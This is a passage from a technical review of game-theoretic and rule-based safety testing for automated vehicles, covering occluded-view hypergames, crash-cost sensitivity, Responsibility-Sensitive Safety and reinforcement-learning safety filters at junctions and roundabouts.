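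Tian and colleagues compared the simulated drivers with recordings from a T-junction. The model closely reproduced two scenes. Its average speeds were lower than the real ones but changed with the number of cars in much the same way. These checks support the way the simulated cars move, but don't cover how often the cars crash.

### Drivers who play different games

In the level-k simulation, every driver knows where the other cars are, but on a real road a van may hide an oncoming car. *I Know You Can't See Me* (Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2021) models such situations with a hypergame, in which the players may have different ideas of who is playing and what the options and payoffs are.

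Hypergames also have levels, but these describe what players know about each other's view of the game, not how many steps they reason. At level 0, everyone plays the same game, as if no vehicle blocked anyone's view. At level 1, each player's game includes only the vehicles that player can see. At level 2, a player also knows that others may be playing a different game. Kahn and colleagues use level 2 only for the automated vehicle under test.

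Suppose a car follows a van through a left turn, and the van hides that car and an oncoming car from each other. Each car's driver plays a game that includes only himself and the van. Both drivers may choose sensible moves in their own games and still collide.

A blocked view isn't dangerous if the turning driver would have waited anyway. The researchers therefore calculate risk as

risk = smallest gap if all drivers see each other − smallest gap if each plans only for the vehicles in view.

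If the cars would pass 6 metres apart with a clear view but collide with the blocked one, the risk is 6 metres. The search for dangerous scenes works as follows:

1. Take a scene with a left or right turn from recordings of a busy Canadian intersection.
2. Add a vehicle at many possible positions along the lanes, with speeds drawn from the recordings.
3. Trace the lines of sight, and keep the scenes in which the added vehicle hides one car from another.
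4. Solve a separate game for each driver, leaving out the cars that driver can't see.
5. Carry out all the plans together, and keep the scene if they lead to a crash.
6. Discard it if the drivers see each other at once and an emergency manoeuvre prevents the crash.

The payoffs are safety and progress, as in Sarkar and colleagues' junction games, and the drivers plan 6 seconds ahead. Kahn and colleagues used only one kind of planner, based on a Nash equilibrium between waiting and proceeding, so their results can be used to compare two sources of test scenes but not different planners.

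| | Recordings alone | With added vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a blocked view | 1,534 | 105,914 |
| Crashes caused by it | 2 | 80 |
| Crashes per scene | 1 in 767 | 1 in 1,324 |

The method found 40 times as many crashes from the same recordings, which the paper calls a 4000% speedup. The gain came from creating many more scenes, since the share of scenes that ended in a crash did not rise (last row, calculated from the other two). That share is very uncertain for the recordings alone, which had only two crashes.

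In 69 of the 80 crashes, a driver had followed another vehicle through a turn without being able to see oncoming traffic. Kahn and colleagues call this "tagging on". On average, the colliding drivers could see each other for only 1.65 seconds before impact. Drivers typically take 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to react, so these drivers had almost no time left to brake.

The 80 crashes provide situations to test, but they can't be used to estimate a crash rate because nobody knows how often vehicles line up in these ways on real roads. The drivers also ignored what they couldn't see, so a planner that slows down near a blocked view might avoid many of these crashes.

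### How one payoff changes the crash rate

Even when all drivers can see each other, the predicted crash rate depends heavily on the payoffs. In the mixed equilibrium of the one-shot game of chicken, two drivers crash with probability 1/U², where U is the penalty for a crash, measured in seconds.

| Crash cost U | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 9 encounters |
| 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
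| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Lowering U from 100 to 3 seconds, the value that best fitted the pedestrians in Soni and Fox's trial, makes crashes about 1,100 times as common. This illustrates how sensitive such a model can be, but it isn't an estimate for any vehicle, because real road users can brake and react, and people don't play this equilibrium.

One remedy is to test with a range of models. Tian and colleagues used three kinds of traffic and found that a 7-metre yielding distance works only among cautious drivers, while 12 metres works in all three. But all their simulated drivers share the same payoffs and one-second horizon, so the tests don't cover a driver who values a crash differently or looks further ahead.

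A range of driver models also doesn't give an overall crash rate unless the tester knows how common each type of driver is. Suppose both drivers have a crash cost of 100 in 99% of encounters and a crash cost of 3 in the other 1%. The reckless pairs in that 1% cause 92% of the crashes and raise the average to about 1 crash in 830 encounters, 12 times the rate without them. A small error in their share would change the result more than careful modelling of everyone else.

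Calibration, or fitting the payoffs to recorded behaviour, can rule out clearly wrong values. It helps less with the crash penalty, because ordinary recordings contain few encounters in which that penalty changes what anyone does. Khakpour and colleagues found the same problem with a similar weight.

Encounters left out of the fitting, called held-out data, provide a further check. A thousand of them without a crash would rule out a crash rate of 1 in 9, but would not be enough to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, because even the higher rate would probably produce no crashes.

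Held-out data also come from encounters with existing vehicles, but the test is meant to assess a new one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a simulator that predicts the crash rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. The engineers then change the policy, and once in 100 million cases the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include that reaction, because the old policy never provoked it, so its accuracy for the old policy doesn't guarantee accuracy for the new one.

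### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, propose a test that needs no equilibrium and no crash cost. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formalises the legal duty to take reasonable care. It aims to ensure that the vehicle never causes a crash, but doesn't promise that it will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it.

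RSS has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as "given, not taken", be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case the rear car has to allow for: the front car brakes at B, while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at b.

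Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s². The safe distance then depends on how hard the front car might brake.

| Hardest assumed braking, B | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 14.6 m |
| 8 m/s² | 19.3 m |
| 10 m/s² | 22.1 m |
| Unlimited | 33.4 m |

RSS thus replaces assumptions about what drivers want with assumptions about how they might move. The distance changes gradually with B, unlike the crash rate in the game of chicken, but the guarantee no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than assumed. If B is unlimited, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. *VLM-CASE* (2026) argues that no single set suits all conditions, citing studies in which values that matched average human driving could make driving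 too risky in bad weather and too slow in good conditions.

Under the third rule of RSS, a vehicle without priority may not take the right of way, and a vehicle with priority must still brake for a driver who pushes in if braking would avoid a crash. According to Mobileye's *paving the way toward safer roads for all*, the vehicle may even break traffic laws to avoid a collision, provided it doesn't cause another one.

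This rules out the small deliberate threat in Sequential Chicken. It may also leave the vehicle open to people who push in because they know it will stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues try to avoid excessive caution in another way, by letting the vehicle affect other people's driving. They reject a rule that would let it change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust, because a vehicle following that rule would block traffic.

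### Short rules and longer plans

Sarkar and colleagues object that RSS covers short-term reactions, based on the vehicles' current speeds, while a strategic planner chooses a sequence of moves. A plan can be safe at every moment so far and still lead to a hazard. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also interprets the RSS guarantee as promising only that the vehicle won't cause a collision within the next second or two.

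Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer this kind of objection with a proof by induction. A car starts at a safe distance from the car in front. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car must brake, after its response time, until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The definition of a safe distance ensures that this braking comes in time. The car is then safe again and the argument repeats, so it never hits the car in front, however long it drives. This means that a seemingly harmless move can't lead the car to cause a crash much later. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to check the part of RSS that concerns distances along the lane, and also proved that it prevents collisions.

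The reply is convincing for collisions as long as the assumptions hold. The vehicle also has to detect the other car, because RSS can't guarantee a safe distance from a car that the sensors miss (*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, 2025). Tagging on shows why RSS needs more than the distance formula. A driver who follows a van through a turn may keep a safe distance from the van, so only the rule about limited visibility requires him to hold back.

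The RSS proof doesn't address deadlock. A vehicle that waits at a junction forever breaks none of the five RSS rules, but Tian and colleagues' simulation would record a deadlock. A game-based test can therefore reveal a problem that RSS would miss.

### Adding a filter while the vehicle drives

A safety rule can also correct a vehicle's decisions as it drives. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, first tried to teach safety through rewards, training 30 driving policies on a roundabout or an intersection in Aachen with three kinds of safety reward. The discount factor γ was 0.99 per tenth of a second, or 0.90 per second, so rewards over the next few seconds counted substantially in training.

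| What the reward penalised | Collisions per km, familiar map | Collisions per km, new map |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time before a collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| An unsafe next step | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Losing the ability to stop safely | 0.05 | 0.59 |

These figures include contact with the edge of the lane, and a collision between two vehicles counts twice. During training, while the policies were still trying random actions, those trained with the best reward had 0.38 to 0.64 collisions per kilometre. The finished policies collided much less often on the familiar map, but even those trained with the best reward collided about 12 times as often on the new map as on the familiar one. Xu and colleagues concluded that learning alone doesn't make a policy safe on new roads, and added a filter between the policy and the controls.

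Ten times a second, the filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. If the policy's next action would make a safe stop impossible, the filter changes the action just enough to keep one possible. If it finds no such change, the vehicle brakes. A safe stop remains available after every step, which guarantees safety by the same kind of induction as in RSS.

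Xu and colleagues tested the filter on ten deliberately unsafe policies from early in training. The policies had 1.39 collisions per kilometre without the filter and none with it, even on the new map. Filters that checked only the next step still allowed between 0.25 and 1.22 collisions per kilometre. More vehicles also reached their destinations with the new filter, because crashes no longer removed them from the road.

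The researchers then replaced 1,264 human drivers recorded at the roundabout with filtered policies. The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and nobody crashed. But the filter contains no right-of-way rule. The automated vehicles were more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating car if it was more than 1.39 seconds away, whereas human drivers gave way until the gap was 3.89 seconds. In one case, a circulating car with priority had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. Under the Vienna Convention, forcing a driver to slow that abruptly would probably count as failing to give way.

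Part of the time saved therefore came from taking priority. This was safe in the simulation because every vehicle was automated, cooperative and able to share its position and route without delay. A human driver in the roundabout wouldn't have that information and might not brake in time. The recordings also excluded periods with pedestrians or cyclists, so the result doesn't show how the filter would work around them.

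### Which vehicle should change its driving?

When several vehicles create a risk together, *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) estimates each automated vehicle's responsibility for it. It does this during training, in simulated motorway merges that also include human-style drivers. The program predicts several ways in which others might respond to the vehicle's action and measures the risk in the worst quarter of them. Any excess over the risk under a safer reference policy in the same situation counts as the vehicle's responsibility. Vehicles with more responsibility have to reduce their risk more.

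In dense traffic, 4.67% of runs using Teng and colleagues' method ended in a crash, compared with 10.67% for the rival method with the fewest crashes. When they divided responsibility equally instead, the crash rate rose to 6.67% and the average speed fell from 21.97 to 13.90 metres per second. The equal division apparently made vehicles slow down even when they had done little to create the danger.

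The crash rate was low, but all the merging cars got onto the main road without a crash in only 31% of runs. In another 64%, nobody crashed but at least one car failed to merge. The 31% success rate was still higher than that of the best rival method, which succeeded in 18.67% of runs.

This method also assigns responsibility differently from traffic law. It considers how much risk a vehicle could have avoided, and its formula has no term for priority. If a merging car pushes in and the main-road car fails to brake, the method may hold both responsible, even though only the merging car broke the priority rule. The estimate depends on how well the program predicts other drivers' responses, and Teng and colleagues note that drawing more samples from the model does not correct the model's bias.
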